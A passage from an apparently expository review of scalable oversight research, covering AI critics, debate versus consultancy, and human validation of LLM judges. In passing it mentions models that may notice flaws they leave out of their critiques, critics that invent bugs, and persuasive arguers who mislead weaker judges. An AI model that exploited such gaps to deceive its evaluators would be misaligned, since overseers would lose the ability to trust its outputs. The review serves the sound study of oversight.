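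People may overlook a flaw but recognise it once someone points it out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this with summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Labelers wrote some deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw they had hidden in each. Other labelers then looked for flaws, either alone or with eight critiques from a language model. They found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% with them.

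The researchers asked the writer of each misleading summary to review the criticisms, to check whether labelers had found more flaws simply by accepting every complaint the model made. The writers considered 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the labelers had not become noticeably less selective. But even with help, the labelers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The models may also have detected some flaws that they did not describe, according to a separate comparison of the two abilities.

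#### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had broken, so the location of each bug was known. They tested each bug on an existing critic, aiming for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.

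Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the altered code, spending about 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and secondly because they were unfamiliar with some of the software libraries.

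CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Some contractors started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. These teams of contractor and model caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and invented fewer, though they still invented more than unassisted contractors. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people 60% of the time.

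The researchers then ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person saw the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. When second reviewers saw no critique, they gave "flawless" answers such a low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, and the critique may have swayed some reviewers.

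#### Finding faults and choosing the better answer

People who find more faults do not necessarily reach the right verdict. In another experiment by McAleese and colleagues, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Showing them critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices.

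This failure matters because the task is closer than bug-hunting to the pairwise votes that researchers use to validate LLM judges. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was too weak. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. They used an early critic, and a current one might well do better.

OpenAI has since built a stronger code reviewer, which can search a whole project and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that CriticGPT was unsuitable for practical use. They designed the new reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, even if it missed some bugs, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They weigh the benefit of a comment as

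$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each $C$ is a cost. Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If catching the bug saves an hour, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 29% chance of being correct. If the bug would cost only 15 minutes, the chance has to be at least 80%.

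Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests they found the comments useful, but it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. The researchers also tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already found. They acknowledge that this test cannot show whether the reviewer's new findings are correct.

### Debate before a judge who knows less

A person who can't find a bug may also be unable to tell a real bug from an invented one. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed as a safety method in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. Each model therefore has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The method depends on the truth being easier to defend than a lie when an equally able opponent is looking for mistakes.

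Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* on QuALITY, the reading task that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

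| Help | Model judges' accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This made model judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. The debate result is encouraging because training on human approval also rewards persuasion. But the researchers selected arguments from existing models and did not train new models to win.

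Much of this success may depend on a tool that checked whether the debaters' quotations came from the story. Khan and colleagues explain that without it, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was true. The tool would have exposed the statistics that Wen and colleagues' model invented, but not the genuine sentences it used misleadingly. The judge would have needed the opposing debater to supply the context for those sentences.

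#### When nothing is hidden from the judge

The judges in this experiment lacked information, but an evaluator may instead lack skill. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions each, using weaker models as judges. On three tasks, the judges could not see an article that the debaters had. On the others, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judges saw everything the debaters saw.

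Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. It also beat an unaided judge when the article was hidden, but not a judge that could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering the question on their own. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges may have had more training in answering questions than in following debates.

They also point out that consultancy is easy to beat if the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. When they let the consultant choose which answer to argue for, the judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When one debater chose instead, the judges were much better at rejecting its wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting its right ones. This comparison matters outside the laboratory because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes,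 a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when debate helps if nothing is hidden. One model answered a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. A copy of the model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much the judge's F1, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, improved when it heard the critic as well as the defence, compared with the defence alone.

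| Task | Debater | Judge | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

In the three successful pairings, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and it rejected about as many correct answers as before. The critics in these pairings were better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' claims. In the other two pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

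Elasky and colleagues recommend checking whether the critic outperforms the judge before relying on this method. But the check requires problems with known answers, and five pairings are too few to establish the rule. The successful pairings also involved the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the pattern.

#### People who start with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large experiment with people. The 507 participants chose between two claims about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Roughly half started with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

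Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy with consultancy stayed about the same (51% before and 49% after). The debate group started with more mistakes to correct, and 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers combined the choices of small groups, giving more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%.

Debate helped models less consistently than it helped people. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (which could be due to chance), and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. The two larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve than people did.

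If human errors are independent of the LLM judge's errors, these figures show how useful each set of human labels would be for validating the judge.

| Human labels | Accuracy | Change in agreement from ten more points of judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, no help | 60% | +2.0 points |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | 78% | +5.6 |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 88% | +7.6 |
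| Carro and colleagues, before debate | 41% | −1.7 |
| Carro and colleagues, after debate | 58% | +1.5 |
| Carro and colleagues, after debate, weighted vote | 65% | +3.1 |

Debate turned weak labels into good ones in Khan and colleagues' experiment, but in Carro and colleagues' experiment it turned labels that would have favoured worse judges into labels that would barely distinguish good judges from bad.

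Confidence can help identify the better labels. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts on which people were at least 75% confident, accuracy rose to 94% in debates where the judge did not ask questions, and 65% of the test questions remained. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 74% accuracy at the same threshold. But filtering by confidence, like letting graders abstain, leaves out many of the hardest questions.

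### People who approve the machine's verdict

Any method that shows people a model's opinion can also make them stop thinking for themselves. Dietz (2026) calls this the rubber-stamp effect in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It is most likely when people see a judge's verdict first and only have to confirm or correct it, especially under time pressure. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the system's verdict first usually agreed with it even when it was wrong.

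If developers validate a judge on labels made this way, part of the agreement comes from the judge's influence on the raters. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the raters who were willing to change their votes after reading GPT-4's judgement could have raised its agreement score even if GPT-4 was wrong. Riley and colleagues' planted marks suggest that professionals usually resist false suggestions, but that the risk of accepting them varies greatly from person to person.

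The order of work also affects which mistakes people can find. For *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced data scientists reviewed LLM judges' criticisms of AI agents. They agreed closely with each other (alpha 0.78) and found that the best judge identified a real error about 88% of the time and also explained it correctly about 65% of the time. But the reviewers read the judge's criticism before giving their own opinion, so it may have influenced them. To save time, they also checked only the steps that a judge had flagged, so the figures do not include errors that every judge missed.

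#### Writing down what an answer must contain

Asking people to grade without seeing any machine verdict keeps them from simply approving it, but Dietz argues that the task is still too hard. A long answer is difficult to sum up in one number, and people often change their standards as they grade. She proposes that people write down the facts an answer must contain, which she calls "nuggets", and that a model only check whether each answer contains them.

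In her example, an expert preparing to grade reports on the avocado trade reads some of them in random order, without the names of the systems that wrote them. The expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico, and a language model rewrites the expert's note as a question about how demand for avocados has contributed to crime. The expert can edit the question, see which reports the model has identified as answering it, and label the fact as essential, desirable or something to avoid. The model then checks every report for the fact. It is not allowed to add facts of its own.

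The division of labour is sensible, because matching a stated fact to a text is easier to check than an overall score. Zouhar and colleagues succeeded with translation rules that work similarly. However, Dietz describes a prototype and does not report testing whether it makes experts more accurate or less prone to anchoring.

The method could also miss important errors. Experts who start from the systems' reports may not think of a fact that every report omits. A report could also include all the essential facts and add a false claim without losing points, unless an expert had listed that claim as something to avoid. HealthBench's criteria have the same weakness. For unsolved problems, experts may not know which facts belong on the list.

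### Questions whose answers nobody knows

Sandwiching results might apply to unsolved problems because the evaluator is in much the same position. Khan and colleagues' judges read the same kind of debate they would have read if nobody had known the answer. Stronger debaters also made judges more accurate in that study and, to a smaller extent, in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. If this trend continued, people could supervise models on harder questions as the models improved.

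In most of these debates, one of the two answers was correct and the debaters had what they needed to defend it. On an unsolved problem, both answers may be wrong, or both models may share a mistake that neither challenges. Khan and colleagues add that their debaters' training had encouraged honesty, so the results may not hold for deceptive models. Evidence may also be harder to check, since a scientific argument can depend on hundreds of papers instead of one short story.

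Some evidence suggests that help becomes less effective as the gap between evaluator and model grows. McAleese and colleagues' critics failed to help on programming problems that were hard enough to fool the contractors. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four games in which every method of supervision, including debate, became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger. Supervision may still work on unsolved problems, but success on easier ones is not enough to show that it will.

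Agreement with assisted labels can also overstate an LLM judge's accuracy. If the assistant and the judge are similar models, they may overlook the same bug. A person who relies on the assistant will then probably overlook it too, which raises the judge's agreement score. Researchers can measure this risk by planting errors and recording which ones both the judge and the assisted people miss. They can also reduce it by using a different model as the assistant, though models from different developers often make the same mistakes.
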